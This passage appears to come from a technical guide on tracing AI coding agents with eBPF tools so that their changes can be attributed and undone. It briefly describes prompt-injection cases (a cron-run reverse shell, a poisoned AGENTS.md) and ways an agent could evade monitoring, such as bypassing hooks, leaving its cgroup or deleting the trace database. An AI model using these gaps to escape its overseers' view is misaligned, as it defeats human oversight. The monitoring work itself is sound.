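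The event also doesn't show **whether the remote side acted**. The process's exit status helps a little. In Tetragon's example with `https://ebpf.io`, `curl` exits with status 60 because it couldn't verify the server's certificate. It had connected and exchanged data but never sent the request. A status of 0 doesn't prove success, because `curl` returns 0 even for an error page from the server unless the command includes `--fail`.

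### Why network events can name the wrong process

The kernel does much of its network processing outside the context of the process that owns the socket. For example, a packet for `curl` may arrive on a processor that is running a text editor, and the kernel handles it immediately. An eBPF program attached to the packet-handling code then reads the editor's PID instead of `curl`'s.

Tetragon uses socket tracking, which needs Linux 5.3 or later, to match network events to the process that created the socket. `sk_alloc`, the function that creates a socket, runs while the requesting process is current, so a policy can store the socket and its process in a map at that point. When the socket appears in a later event, Tetragon replaces the PID it found with the one from the map.

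```yaml
- call: "sk_alloc"
  syscall: false
  args:
  - index: 1
    type: "int"
    label: "family"
  return: true
  returnArgAction: "TrackSock"
  returnArg:
    type: "sock"
    index: 0
- call: "__sk_free"
  syscall: false
  selectors:
  - matchActions:
    - action: NoPost
    - action: UntrackSock
      argSock: 0
  args:
  - type: "sock"
    index: 0
```

The entry for `__sk_free` deletes the socket from the map when the kernel frees it. `NoPost` keeps that bookkeeping out of the log.

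Tetragon's 1.7.0 release notes mention two limits that the documentation now covers: overflow of the map that links sockets to processes, and sockets that processes share. The map has a fixed size and discards the least recently used entries when it is full, so Tetragon can lose track of which process owns a long-idle connection. A forked child inherits its parent's sockets, but the map holds only one process per socket, so Tetragon may attribute data sent by the child to the parent.

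A policy that tracks `sk_alloc` also misses the sockets of incoming connections, because the kernel creates them with a different function that copies the listening socket. For a server such as the one in step (e), the policy can apply `TrackSock` to the return value of `inet_csk_accept`, which passes each new connection to the server's process.

The hooks on `tcp_connect` and `tcp_sendmsg` normally run in the process that made the call, so a policy that covers only outgoing connections doesn't need tracking.

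### UDP

UDP sends separate packets without opening a connection first. A program may call `sendto` with a new address each time and never call `connect`, so a policy that hooks only connections can miss this traffic. DNS lookups usually use UDP, and HTTP/3 also runs over it.

A hook on `udp_sendmsg` gives the process and the number of bytes. If the socket has no fixed destination, the kernel's socket object has no remote address, so Tetragon's `sock` type reports an empty one. A hook on `ip_send_skb`, which receives the finished packet, can supply the addresses and ports through Tetragon's `skb` type. IPv6 traffic needs the corresponding functions `udpv6_sendmsg` and `ip6_send_skb`.

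Recording name lookups can also supply some missing host names, and Tracee has events that decode these lookups. On many Linux systems, though, `curl` sends its lookups to a local resolver service, which queries an outside server or answers from its cache. The log may then contain the lookup under the resolver's process, or not at all.

### Local sockets that hand work to a daemon

A UNIX socket connects two processes on the same machine, and a program usually finds it by a path. Through one of these sockets, an agent's command can have another process make changes on its behalf. Suppose the agent runs:

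```sh
docker run --rm -v /home/dev/app:/app alpine rm /app/old.log
```

The `docker` program sends a request to the Docker daemon through `/var/run/docker.sock`. The daemon starts a container, which runs `rm`. The log contains the deletion, but `rm` does not descend from the agent's shell, so attributing the deletion to the agent requires the methods for linking daemon work to the agent. A PostgreSQL client can also delete rows through a UNIX socket, but then the log contains only the server's changes to the database files.

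Hooks on TCP functions never run for these connections, while `security_socket_connect` does. Since version 1.7.0, Tetragon can decode the socket's path there and filter on it:

```yaml
- call: "security_socket_connect"
  syscall: false
  args:
  - index: 1
    type: "sockaddr"
```

Without a filter, this entry also records the destinations of TCP connections. A filter can miss connections because Tetragon reads the path that the program passed. On most distributions `/var/run` is a link to `/run`, so a filter for `/run/docker.sock` would miss the command above. Some sockets have abstract names that don't exist in the filesystem, and a container may have the Docker socket mounted at another path.

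The hook runs before the kernel checks the permissions on the socket file, so the log also contains refused attempts. This makes it easy to test from the agent's shell, where access should fail:

```sh
curl -s --unix-socket /var/run/docker.sock http://localhost/version
```

The command should print nothing and still produce an event with the path.

### The events for steps (e) and (f)

With these hooks and two more for servers, `security_socket_bind` and `inet_csk_accept`, the log should look roughly like this. The addresses and byte counts are invented.

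```text
step  process  pid   event    detail
(e)   python3  4317  exec     -m http.server 8080, cwd /home/dev/app
(f)   curl     4318  exec     ... -d @config.yaml https://register.example/v1/projects
(e)   python3  4317  bind     0.0.0.0:8080
(f)   curl     4318  connect  tcp 192.168.1.20:51544 -> 203.0.113.7:443
      curl     4318  sendmsg  517 bytes, then 80, then 214
      curl     4318  close
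      curl     4318  exit     status 0
      sh       4312  exit     status 0
```

The two steps overlap because the shell starts the server in the background. The log has no exit event for `python3`, so either the server is still running or the tracer lost the event. If port 8080 had already been in use, the log would contain the same `bind` attempt, followed by an exit with status 1.

Before stopping the server, a person needs to confirm that PID 4317 still belongs to it. `ps -o lstart=,args= -p 4317` prints the start time and command line of the process that now has that PID, and both should match the launch event.

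After stopping the server, the developer would still need to find out whether anyone downloaded the private key, `deploy.key`, while it ran. `python3 -m http.server` serves every file in its working directory, which contains the key, and the address 0.0.0.0 makes it accept connections on all the machine's network interfaces. Anyone who could reach port 8080 could have downloaded the key. The script sent the server's log to `/dev/null`, but events from `inet_csk_accept` would show who connected. The file policy for the workspace records only writes, so the developer would also need a rule for reads of `deploy.key` to find out whether the server opened it.

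For step (f), the log gives the address, the time and the name of the file that `curl` sent, but not the request body. The developer can reconstruct the body from the contents of `config.yaml` when `curl` ran by removing the line breaks, as `curl` does when it reads a file with `-d @`.

| Step | What the log establishes | What a person still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| (e) | Which process to stop, its port, and its working directory | Whether it is still running, who connected, and which files they read |
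| (f) | The URL, the remote address, the file sent, and that `curl` received some response | Whether the service accepted the request, what it created, and how to remove it |

The response to step (f) might have included the new registration's number, which the developer would need to cancel it. The script wrote that response to `/dev/null`, so the developer has to ask the service for the number. The service may not allow the request to be reversed.

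## Tying each event to the agent and the instruction behind it

The log mixes events from `setup.sh` with events from everything else on the machine. Suppose the developer corrects `config.yaml` a minute after the script overwrites it. The log then contains two sets of writes to inode 101, and an undo tool that treats both as the agent's will discard the developer's correction. To avoid that, the tool needs attribution, a link from each event to the agent, command or model turn that caused it.

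The broadest level of attribution is the session, which lasts from when the agent program starts until it exits. Knowing the session is enough to undo everything the agent did. Knowing the shell command, such as `sh setup.sh`, lets the developer undo the script's changes and keep a test file that the agent created earlier. A model turn is one response from the model, which can request several commands at once or edit a file without running any. Linking events to a turn lets the developer undo the changes from that response and find the text that prompted it, which might be a user's request or an instruction hidden in a web page.

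### Identifying the agent's session

The simplest way to identify a session is to run the agent in its own container. The container runtime puts each container in its own cgroup, a group of processes that the kernel manages together. A new process starts in its parent's cgroup and stays there unless a process with the necessary permission moves it, so every event from the container's cgroup belongs to the session. This works only if nothing else runs in the container, but many development containers also run the editor's server and the developer's own terminal.

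Tracers identify a container by its cgroup path. Tetragon could miss plain Docker containers until version 1.7.0 added path patterns such as `/docker/`, so developers on older versions should check that the agent's events include a container ID.

If the agent doesn't run in a container, the tracer can use process ancestry to tie events to it. In Falco, the condition `proc.apid=4200` matches any event from a descendant of process 4200, and `proc.aname` matches ancestors by name. The developer still has to identify the agent's own process, and Sysdig found that the way to do this differs for each of three coding agents. Claude Code runs as a Bun binary whose path depends on the installation, Codex CLI has its own binary, and Gemini CLI runs in the system's shared Node.js interpreter, so a rule that matched the interpreter would treat every Node.js program on the machine as an agent.

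Tetragon can follow an agent's descendants inside the kernel:

```yaml
selectors:
- matchBinaries:
  - operator: "In"
    values:
    - "/usr/local/bin/codex"
    followChildren: true
```

According to Tetragon's *Selectors*, this filter misses any child process that the agent created before the policy loaded, and Tetragon accepts at most 64 sections with this filter. The page also says that the filter follows child processes by default, which seems inconsistent with having a separate `followChildren` option, so it is safest to set the option and test it. The `matchPIDs` filter with `followForks: true` starts from a process ID instead, so the developer has to write the policy after the agent has started.

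Tetragon 1.7.0 added a related filter, `matchParentBinaries`. In the documentation commit, *docs*, Kobrin describes the filter as matching the program that launched the current process or, with `followChildren`, any of its ancestors. The filter leaves out the agent's own process, which keeps the agent's caches and session files out of the log but also omits its direct edits to source files. It needs the option `--parents-map-enabled`, which is off by default because it uses extra memory.

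In Tracee, `--scope tree=4200` selects events from the descendants of process 4200, according to Aqua Security. A separate option, `follow`, extends other filters to the children of the processes they match.

These kernel filters all discard events from processes outside the agent's tree, so if the agent changes a file through a daemon, the log contains no event for the change. An undo record should therefore keep every change in the workspace, whichever process made it, and attribute the changes afterwards.

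### Where process ancestry breaks

The web server from step (e) leaves the agent's process tree as soon as the script ends. When a process exits, the kernel gives its surviving children a new parent, usually process 1 or a subreaper (a process that has registered to adopt orphans, such as the user's systemd instance). A tracer that looks up the ancestors of `python3` after that finds systemd but not the agent. Falco's ancestor fields probably lose the link, because Falco updates its process table when a parent exits. Tetragon writes `parent_exec_id` into the launch event while `sh` is still running, so its log still links the server to the agent.

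Long-running daemons cause two attribution errors. The container from `docker run ... rm /app/old.log` descends from the Docker daemon, so its changes look unrelated to the agent. With build tools such as Gradle, the first build starts a background process, and later builds hand their work to it. Ancestry then links the output of those later builds to the right session, but to the first build command instead of the one that requested the work.

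In the Docker case, the arguments can link the process in the container back to the `docker` command that started it. The launch event for the `docker` client contains `rm /app/old.log`, and a process with exactly those arguments starts in a new container moments later. A wrapper around `docker` can make the match more certain by adding a label with the command's identifier, which Docker stores with the container.

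If the agent adds a line to the user's crontab, the table of jobs that the cron daemon runs, the job may run hours or days later as a descendant of cron, which breaks its link to the agent. The crontab edit itself happens inside the agent's process tree, but the file is normally under `/var/spool/cron`, so a policy restricted to `/home/dev/app` won't record it. The policy should also cover that directory, `/etc/cron.d` and the user's systemd units.

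The table compares five ways of attributing an event. The environment marker is a variable that identifies the command and that child processes inherit.

| Case | Ancestors looked up later | Ancestors logged at launch | Cgroup | Environment marker | Labels on files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `curl` in step (f) | Linked | Linked | Linked | Linked | Linked |
| `python3` after `sh` exits | Lost | Linked | Linked | Linked | Linked |
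| Program run through `sudo` | Linked | Linked | Linked | Usually removed by `sudo` | Linked |
| Container started by the Docker daemon | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Linked if it reads a labelled file |
| Job in a crontab the agent wrote | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Linked |

### AgentSight: lineage, time and matching text

Process ancestry can establish that the agent ran `sh setup.sh`, but the request for that command is in the model's response, which reaches the agent over an encrypted connection. AgentSight, the research tracer from Zheng and colleagues, reads the response with uprobes on `SSL_read` and `SSL_write`, the library functions a program calls to receive decrypted data and to send data encrypted. Model services send the text piece by piece, so AgentSight's daemon joins the fragments of each response.

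The daemon then looks for system events that the response could have caused. It checks whether each event comes from the agent's process tree and falls within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response. It also compares file names, URLs and commands in the response with system call arguments. The second language model judges the finished trace but doesn't create any links.

For `setup.sh`, the launch of `sh` would satisfy all three checks if the agent ran the command immediately. The rename of `settings.json.tmp` would satisfy fewer, since that name appears only in the script, and `curl` might not connect until after the window has closed. Lineage would still link both events to the session. Many coding agents also wait for the developer to approve a command, and if that takes a few seconds, even the launch of `sh` would fall outside the window.

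Events are harder to link to the right response when agents work in parallel. Zheng and colleagues traced a team of six Claude Code subagents, which produced 3,153 events after merging, and found that the subagents were delaying one another through file locks. If two subagents ran `npm test` at the same moment, neither the timing nor the command text would show which subagent ran which command. The paper does not report how often AgentSight linked an event to the wrong response, in this case or any other.

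Whether the TLS probes work also depends on how the agent's developers built it. According to AgentSight's documentation, Claude Code and Node.js contain their own copies of the encryption library, so probes on the system's copy capture nothing from them. AgentSight finds the agent's binary and attaches its probes there. It can't do this for the code editor Cursor, so it reads Cursor's session files instead and again depends on a log that the agent's own program writes.

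By default, `agentsight record` saves its database in the current directory. If that is the workspace, the agent can delete the database even when root owns the file, because deleting a file requires write permission only on its directory.

### Agent-Warden: marks that pass through files

Agent-Warden, from Cui and colleagues, does not read the model's traffic. It marks the agent's process at the start and passes the mark on by four rules:

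1. When a marked process creates another process, the new process is marked too. A process keeps its mark when it launches a new program.
2. When a marked process writes to a regular file, the file's inode receives the mark. A rename leaves the mark on the inode.
3. When an unmarked process reads from a marked file, the process receives the mark.
4. When a marked process exits, its parent receives the mark.

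The paper expresses these rules as a Boolean matrix over all processes and files, but a single event changes only one entry:

```text
mark(destination) = mark(destination) OR mark(source)
```

For a write, the source is the process and the destination is the file, and a read reverses them. Since OR never turns a 1 into a 0, later events never remove a mark. `config.yaml` stays marked even if the developer rewrites the whole file by hand.

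The third rule is what follows work into a scheduled job. It can also spread the mark into the developer's own work:

```text
event                                  newly marked
agent creates sh                       sh
sh writes config.yaml                  config.yaml
developer's editor reads config.yaml   the editor
editor saves notes.md                  notes.md
```

Cui and colleagues added the fourth rule so that short-lived helper processes stay connected to the agent, and they accept that a parent may be marked even if it used nothing its child produced. They note that the parent at exit may be a subreaper such as systemd. If the first rule applies to systemd as it does to any other process, every service that systemd starts afterwards would carry the agent's mark.

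To test the design, Cui and colleagues had an agent run a script that wrote a temporary file, which `mv` then renamed. A separate monitoring script, outside the agent's process tree, read the renamed file through `cat`. Agent-Warden linked that read to the agent. Langfuse, which logs an agent's activity from inside the application, did not record the read because nobody had instrumented the monitoring script.

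Agent-Warden passed this test in all 30 runs with each way of storing marks, on both the x86-64 and the ARM machine. Thirty successes out of 30 are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%, and every run used the same prepared script. The test also did not count the unrelated processes that received a mark. This omission matters more for a design that favours extra links.

The slowdown was between 0.2% and 3.5% on a synthetic workload that repeated process launches, file reads, writes and renames 1,000 times. On the x86-64 machine, the variation between rounds was larger than the average slowdown.

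Agent-Warden can lose a file's mark when memory runs short or the machine restarts, so it is most likely to miss long-delayed effects, such as those of a weekly job. Cui and colleagues suggest storing the mark in the file's extended attributes instead, which would be lasting but somewhat slower.

### AgentLoupe: a label for each request

Agent-Warden's mark only distinguishes the agent from everything else. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, replace it with a number that identifies the exchange with the model:

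1. A uprobe on `SSL_write` captures the agent's request before encryption, and the eBPF program scans it for keywords that identify a prompt.
2. If the prompt is new and independent, the program takes the next number in a rising sequence, the `chain_id`, and assigns it to the thread that sent the prompt.
3. Processes that the thread creates inherit the number.
4. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the number under the file's inode. Connecting or sending on a socket stores it for that socket.
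5. A process that later opens or executes the file, or receives data on the socket, takes the stored number.

Every event carries the number of its process, so the daemon can group events without comparing times or text.

The same file can pass through several requests, so Bao and colleagues limit how labels spread. A new prompt starts a new chain even if the agent has just read a file from an older one, and the log links the two. A label can't replace a newer label or one from another session. AgentLoupe logs the transfers it refuses. Users can also set an expiry time or exclude noisy paths.

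In the main demonstration, an attacker's request led the agent to write `payload.sh` and an hourly crontab entry that ran it. When cron started the job, the script opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives a remote machine control of a command line. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries over five exchanges with the model and linked the connection back to those exchanges. All five shared one chain, so a label seems to identify a user's request and the turns that follow from it, rather than a single model turn.

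The job was in root's crontab, which suggests that the agent had root access during the test. An agent with that access could also have stopped the tracer.

In another demonstration, one session wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for project guidance, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file, in 126 log entries. Process ancestry could not have linked them because they had separate process trees.

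The published rules can complicate undo by labelling processes that have nothing to do with the agent. Cron has to open the labelled crontab to read the new entry, and opening the file gives cron the label. Cron's later children would then inherit it, including a nightly backup that the developer set up months ago, unless an expiry time or an exclusion prevented this. Agent-Warden instead passes on the label only when a process reads at least one byte of the file.

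An event could also get the wrong request's label when an agent handles several requests at once. If one thread sends prompts for two subagents, a command from the earlier prompt may start after the thread has switched to the later prompt's number.

Bao and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, five runs each, and measured AgentSight on the same machine. The table also includes results from AgentSight's own paper, which used different hardware and an older version of Claude Code.

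| Slowdown | Reading a repository | Writing code | Compiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | 3.4% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| AgentLoupe without label propagation | 1.7% | 3.1% | -0.1% |
| AgentLoupe | 4.5% | 8.0% | 7.7% |

Both sets of AgentSight results average 2.9%, but individual tasks differ by up to 2.4 percentage points, which gives a fair idea of the noise in such small samples. For compiling, nearly all of AgentLoupe's 7.7% comes from passing labels between the build's many processes and files.

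Bao and colleagues say they have not measured how often AgentLoupe creates a false link or misses a true one, and they list this as future work. None of the three papers lists a hook for deletions or mode changes. For steps (c) and (d) of `setup.sh`, these designs would therefore record the launches of `rm` and `chmod` but not the resulting file changes, so an undo record would need separate file hooks.

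### What a wrong link costs

An undo tool that follows a false link reverses work that the agent didn't do. In the editor example above, Agent-Warden's rules mark `notes.md`, so undoing the whole session would return the file to its state before the agent started. The developer might lose an afternoon's writing and not notice for days.

If a change isn't linked to the agent that made it, the change stays in place. This is often harmless, since a leftover log file from a scheduled job only takes up a little disk space. But the job's crontab entry keeps making new changes every hour until somebody removes it.

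A missed link can also make it harder to undo other changes. Suppose the agent writes `report.md` and a job it scheduled appends a line later. If the log doesn't connect the job to the agent, the tool finds only that the file has changed since the agent's last known write. The developer might have made that change, so the tool should stop and ask.

Security analysts have good reason to prefer extra links, because someone reviews the trace and can dismiss irrelevant events. An undo tool needs stricter evidence. It can automatically reverse changes from processes that the log ties directly to a command through a cgroup or launch record. If changes are linked only through a shared file, a time window or similar text, the tool can list them for the developer to review, with scheduled jobs and running servers at the top.

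If a tool copies each file's current contents just before the undo, the user can also recover from a false link. The copies don't help with a missed link, so the tool can reasonably include more doubtful changes in the list.

### Joining the log to the agent's tool calls

The agent program can already provide much of what AgentSight recovers from encrypted traffic. Many coding agents can run a hook script before each tool call, and the script receives the exact command. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a 280-line bash script that Cursor's hooks run on developers' laptops. Since a rollout in May, it has logged over 13 million calls from more than 1,100 machines, so this kind of logging is practical at scale.

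Prempti, the Falco add-on from May 2026, uses the same method for Claude Code. Falco's rule engine receives each tool call through a UNIX socket, then allows it, denies it or prompts the developer to decide. Events include fields such as `tool.name`, `tool.input_command` and `agent.cwd`, and identifiers for following one event across logs. The command `premptictl mode monitor` makes Prempti log every call without blocking any, which suits an undo record.

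For `setup.sh`, the Prempti event would contain the command `sh setup.sh` and the directory `/home/dev/app`. Shortly afterwards, the kernel log would show a shell launching with the same command text and working directory, so the undo tool can match the two records on text, directory and time. It can then attribute everything done by that shell and its descendant processes to the tool call.

CNCF notes that Prempti records the declared tool call but not the system calls that follow. Grasso adds in *Introducing Prempti* that a determined agent might get around the hook through a path the hook doesn't cover. Joining the tool-call record to the kernel log can expose this, because the kernel log would then contain a command from the agent's process with no matching tool call.

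The two logs also complement each other when the agent edits a file with its built-in editing tool. The agent's main process usually writes the file itself, so no command appears in the kernel log. Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* describes Prempti's coverage as strongest for such structured tools, whose calls name the file. It also recommends running Falco with eBPF alongside Prempti, which runs without a kernel driver.

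Matching events to instructions by command text and time is still a guess when the agent runs the same command several times in quick succession. Some agents also wrap the command in setup code before passing it to a shell, so the text may not match exactly.

### One cgroup and one marker per command

A wrapper around the agent's shell removes most of that guesswork. This one assumes a machine with systemd and an agent whose shell the user can choose:

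```sh
#!/bin/sh
# Installed as /usr/local/bin/agent-sh, owned by root
AGENT_CMD="$(date +%s%N)-$$"
export AGENT_CMD
exec systemd-run --user --scope --quiet \
  --unit="agent-$AGENT_CMD" /bin/bash "$@"
```

The wrapper gives each command a new identifier made from the time and the process number. `systemd-run --scope` runs the command in a new cgroup with that identifier in its name, and the exported variable puts the same identifier in every descendant's environment. The wrapper doesn't need its own log because the launch event for `systemd-run` already has the identifier and the agent's command in its arguments, and the agent can't edit the log that holds this event.

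Adding `%thread.cgroups` to a Falco rule's output puts the cgroup's name in each alert, and `proc.env[AGENT_CMD]` gives the value of the `AGENT_CMD` environment variable. The experimental field `proc.aenv[AGENT_CMD]` also searches up to 20 levels of ancestor processes, which helps when a program such as `sudo` has cleared the variable. Tetragon 1.7.0 can record the variable at each launch, and the `exec_id` connects later file events to that launch. Aqua Security's *sched_process_exec* lists environment variables among the details in Tracee's launch event.

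If the developer controls the program that runs the agent, that program can set `AGENT_CMD` to the tool call's identifier from the model's response. The identifier then links the kernel log directly to the model turn. Otherwise, the undo tool still has to match the command's text with an entry in the tool-call log, but only once per command.

The wrapper also helps with step (e). A cgroup from `systemd-run --scope` exists until its last process exits, so `systemctl --user list-units 'agent-*.scope'` shows which commands have left processes running.

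The scheme is reliable only if the agent isn't trying to evade it. A process can change its own environment, and under `--user` it can probably move itself to another of the user's cgroups. A root helper that creates the cgroups outside the user's control would prevent the move.

The developer can test the scheme by having the agent run this script in the workspace:

```sh
(sleep 2; echo a > late.txt) &
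setsid sh -c 'sleep 2; echo b > detached.txt' &
systemd-run --user touch "$PWD/unit.txt"
echo "touch $PWD/at.txt" | at now + 1 minute
```

The log should contain events for all four files. If `unit.txt` or `at.txt` is missing, a filter is probably discarding events from outside the agent's process tree. The events for `late.txt` and `detached.txt` should come from the command's cgroup, even though the parent process has exited. The event for `unit.txt` should have neither the cgroup nor the variable, because the user's systemd instance started the process that created the file. The `touch` that creates `at.txt` should have the variable but not the cgroup, since `at` saves the caller's environment with the job. Cron doesn't save the caller's environment, so events from a crontab entry have neither.

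## Filtering in the kernel, and what filtering leaves out

Suppose the agent runs `make -j8` on a project with 1,000 C files, each of which includes 200 headers. The compiler makes about four system calls per header (open, fstat, read, close), so the build makes about 800,000 calls for headers alone. It produces 1,000 object files and one program, roughly one new file for every 800 of those calls. These figures are illustrative. `strace -f -c make -j8` counts the real calls, though it slows the build.

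If the build takes a minute on eight processors, a tracer that sent every call would handle about 1,700 events per second per processor. According to the rough thresholds on Falco's troubleshooting page, a rate below about 1,500 should not cause problems, and one above 3,000 may be hard to keep up with. An eBPF program can't make the build wait while the daemon catches up. Trail of Bits' *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)* (2023) gives this as a reason tracers lose events.

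A package install is harder to filter because nearly everything it writes stays on disk. If `npm install` creates 20,000 files, a complete record needs at least 20,000 events. The developer could exclude `node_modules` from the record and plan to delete and reinstall it. Reinstalling restores the published packages, but not any changes the developer had made to them by hand.

### Where each tracer filters

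| Tracer | In the kernel | In user space |
|---|---|---|
| Tetragon | Selectors, rate limits on single hooks, throttling of busy cgroups | Filters on the JSON log, rate limit and aggregation for the log |
| Falco | Choice of system calls | Rule conditions |
| Tracee | Choice of events, probably most scope filters | Probably most filters on event data |

A Tetragon selector is a group of conditions that must all hold. `matchArgs` tests the hooked function's arguments, `matchBinaries` the program's path, `matchNamespaces` the process's namespaces, and `matchReturnArgs` the function's return value. According to Tetragon's documentation, only the first matching selector on a hook takes effect. Its default action is `Post`, which sends the event, but the policy can specify another, such as `NoPost`, which drops it. To exclude some events, a policy therefore puts a `NoPost` selector that matches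 them before a more general selector.

The kernel's verifier has to be able to check the filter, so Tetragon limits its size:

| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Selectors per hook | 5 |
| Values per `matchArgs` condition | 4 in general |
| File paths per condition | 8 on Linux 5.3 and later, 2 on older kernels |
| Length of a path prefix | 256 characters |
| Length of a path ending | 128 characters |
| Process numbers per selector | 4 |
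| Program paths in `matchBinaries` | No practical limit |

The limits on file paths and on the length of prefixes and endings come from a documentation change by puwun (2026). Older copies of the documentation give limits of eight selectors and one value per condition, but the correct limits are five selectors and four values, according to Tetragon's 1.7.0 release notes. A policy that needs more than eight directories can spread them over several selectors.

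Tetragon 1.7.0 can also evaluate CEL (Common Expression Language) conditions inside the kernel. Earlier versions applied CEL only to events that had already reached the daemon. According to the release notes, a CEL filter doesn't match if Tetragon could not read the argument, so the event is dropped unless a later selector matches it. An undo record should keep such events, since the change may still have happened.

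Return-value filters need care because functions signal success differently. Tetragon's documentation suggests using return values to find failed attempts to read `/etc/shadow`, and its example filter keeps calls whose result is not 0. But a successful open returns a descriptor number such as 3, so that filter would also keep successes. `vfs_rename`, by contrast, returns 0 on success.

Namespace filters can stop working without warning when a container restarts. They identify the container by its namespace number, which `lsns` prints, and a restart normally creates a namespace with a new number. The old filter still loads but no longer matches anything the agent does.

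Tetragon then applies a second set of filters to its JSON log. These filters don't affect `tetra getevents`, which normally reads events directly from the daemon, so a developer can see an event in the terminal that is missing from the log. Tetragon's default Kubernetes settings exclude events with an empty pod namespace, which means events from every process running directly on the host. If the agent runs there, the log omits all of the agent's events until someone changes `exportDenyList`.

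### Falco's argument against filtering everything in the kernel

Falco filters out system calls it doesn't need in the kernel, but tests its rules on a single thread in the daemon. A dry run with debug logging prints the calls Falco will collect. In Falco's example, a rule names only `execve` and `execveat`, and Falco adds 16 more, such as `clone` and `chdir`, to keep its record of processes correct.

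Shortening this list by hand can make Falco report wrong paths. One of Falco's suggested sets for load testing includes the calls for launching programs and opening files but leaves out `chdir`. With that set, Falco would probably report the wrong directory for any file that a script writes after `cd build`.

Falco's developers give two reasons for not moving all filtering into the kernel. The application waits while a kernel filter runs, so a slow filter slows the application. The filter also has only the system call's raw arguments, which it can't easily relate to other events.

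The second reason is strongest for tracers that collect system calls. A Tetragon selector on `security_file_permission` can test the file's path directly. As for the first reason, sending an event also takes time in the application, so a short test that rejects an event early can take less time than copying the event to the ring buffer.

Developers of other tools have moved filtering towards the kernel. Datadog, a monitoring company, put most of its file monitor's event evaluation into eBPF programs because events could arrive faster than its daemon could process them. eBPFChirp's *How Cycode Optimized CI/MON eBPF Agent to Handle Thousands of Events* lists early filtering as the first lesson from an eBPF tool that monitors software builds.

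Aqua Security's *Special*, an older page on Tracee's performance, says that only filters in eBPF programs can reduce the number of events sent to user space, but that those programs can't be too big or too slow.

Tracee may run different filters in the kernel depending on the version. A developer can test a file path filter by running Tracee with one that matches no file, such as `--events security_file_open.data.pathname=/nosuch/*`, while `find / > /dev/null` opens thousands of directories. If Tracee's processor use in `top` rises sharply, the events are reaching the daemon before the filter rejects them. Repeating the test with `--scope comm=nosuch` checks a filter on the process name.

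### What tracing costs

Falco publishes sample statistics from a 96-processor x86-64 host, without a date or kernel version. Its programs at the start and end of system calls had each run about 934 billion times, taking an average of 194 and 205 nanoseconds. They produced 48.5 billion events, or one for every 19 calls. At the sample's rate of about 93,500 events per second, that total represents six days of activity. The two programs would then have used about 0.75% of the host's processor time, not counting the daemon.

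At about 0.4 microseconds per call, the 800,000 header calls in the example build would add a third of a second of processor time, too little to slow the agent noticeably. Filtering matters more for the daemon and the log, which have to handle every event the kernel programs send.

A GitHub discussion of Tracee's scalability reports a peak of 9.34 MB of events per second on two 2.5 GHz cores, with lower throughput when the test allowed more cores. If each event takes 1 KB, that is about 9,300 events per second, fewer than the 13,000 or so that the example build would generate unfiltered. The test used the older `tracee-ebpf` program, so current versions may perform differently.

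Tetragon reports its own overhead in the metric `tetragon_overhead_program_seconds_total`. Before version 1.7.0, the metric was in nanoseconds despite its name, so older readings look a billion times too high. `tetra tracingpolicy list` shows the kernel memory that each policy uses. The two policies in the documentation's sample output use 4.25 MB and 7.53 MB.

The Falco and Tracee figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the tools. To compare the tools directly, a developer can set `kernel.bpf_stats_enabled` to 1, run the same build under each tracer, and read each eBPF program's run count and total time from `sudo bpftool prog show`. The developer has to add the daemon's processor time separately.

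### Filters that remove real changes

Dropping reads is safe for an undo record if the developer doesn't need to know what the agent saw. Other common filters can drop changes that an undo tool needs.

Suppose the policy covers only paths that start with `/home/dev/app/`, and the agent runs `mv config.yaml ../` and then appends a line to the moved file. The log contains the rename but not the append, so an undo tool would move the file back with the extra line still in it. If the agent renames the whole workspace to `/home/dev/app-old`, later writes no longer match the prefix. The log may not contain that rename either, because the workspace's parent directory, `/home/dev`, doesn't match the prefix.

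A policy that records only events from `sh` and `python3` would keep five of the eight file events from steps (a) to (d) of `setup.sh`. It would miss the rename by `mv`, the deletion by `rm` and the permission change by `chmod`. Adding those programs helps until the agent installs another interpreter or compiles its own program. Excluding programs that seem harmless is also risky. Someone might exclude `git` because it constantly updates its own files, but `git checkout -- .` overwrites the developer's uncommitted edits.

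**Rate limits on a hook.** With `rateLimit: 5m`, Tetragon doesn't send an event if the same thread has already triggered the hook with the same arguments in the last five minutes. According to Tetragon's documentation, it compares only the first 40 bytes of each argument. All file paths under `/home/dev/app/node_modules/@typescript-eslint/` share their first 40 bytes, so writes to different files there can count as repeats. The policy for the workspace also records inode numbers, which should distinguish writes to different files.

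Inode numbers don't help with repeated writes to one file. Suppose the agent's main process writes `config.yaml` at 10:00, the developer corrects it at 10:02, and the same agent thread overwrites it at 10:03. The limit hides the last write, so someone reading the log would wrongly conclude that the current contents are the developer's. With `rateLimitScope: global`, the developer's write can also hide the agent's write, because Tetragon compares events from all processes.

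Tetragon has several other settings that can remove events:

| Setting | Default | What the log loses |
|---|---|---|
| `--cgroup-rate` | Off | Launches and exits from a cgroup that produces too many |
| `--export-rate-limit` | Off | Events above a set number per minute, whatever they contain |
| `--enable-export-aggregation` | Off; 15-second window when on | Separate entries, and so the exact order, of events it combines |
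| Log rotation | Five old files of 10 MB each | The oldest events |

Tetragon marks the start and end of cgroup throttling with `THROTTLE_START` and `THROTTLE_STOP` events that name the cgroup. If a wrapper gives each command its own cgroup, these events show which command has missing launches. The default Kubernetes settings leave throttle events out of the JSON log, so the gap should appear there without a marker. Tetragon counts the rate on each processor separately, so a process can start on one processor and exit on another that is being throttled. The log then looks as if the process were still running.

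Of these, only rotation removes events by default. The current file and five old ones hold about 60 MB, or about 40,000 events of 1.5 KB. A package install that creates 20,000 files, with one open event and one write event per file, could push all earlier events out of the log. The simplest fix is to raise `--export-file-max-backups`.

Dropping fields rather than whole events also saves space. Excluding `parent` from each event is fairly safe, since `parent_exec_id` still leads to the parent's launch event. An `INCLUDE` filter is riskier because it removes every field not listed in it. The documentation's example keeps only two process identifiers in all events except launches, so write events would lose their file paths.

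### Falco's capture files

Falco logs only rule matches, so fixing a faulty rule later doesn't recover the events it missed. If a rule covers `openat` but not `renameat2`, the log omits the rename in step (b). A capture file preserves the events themselves.

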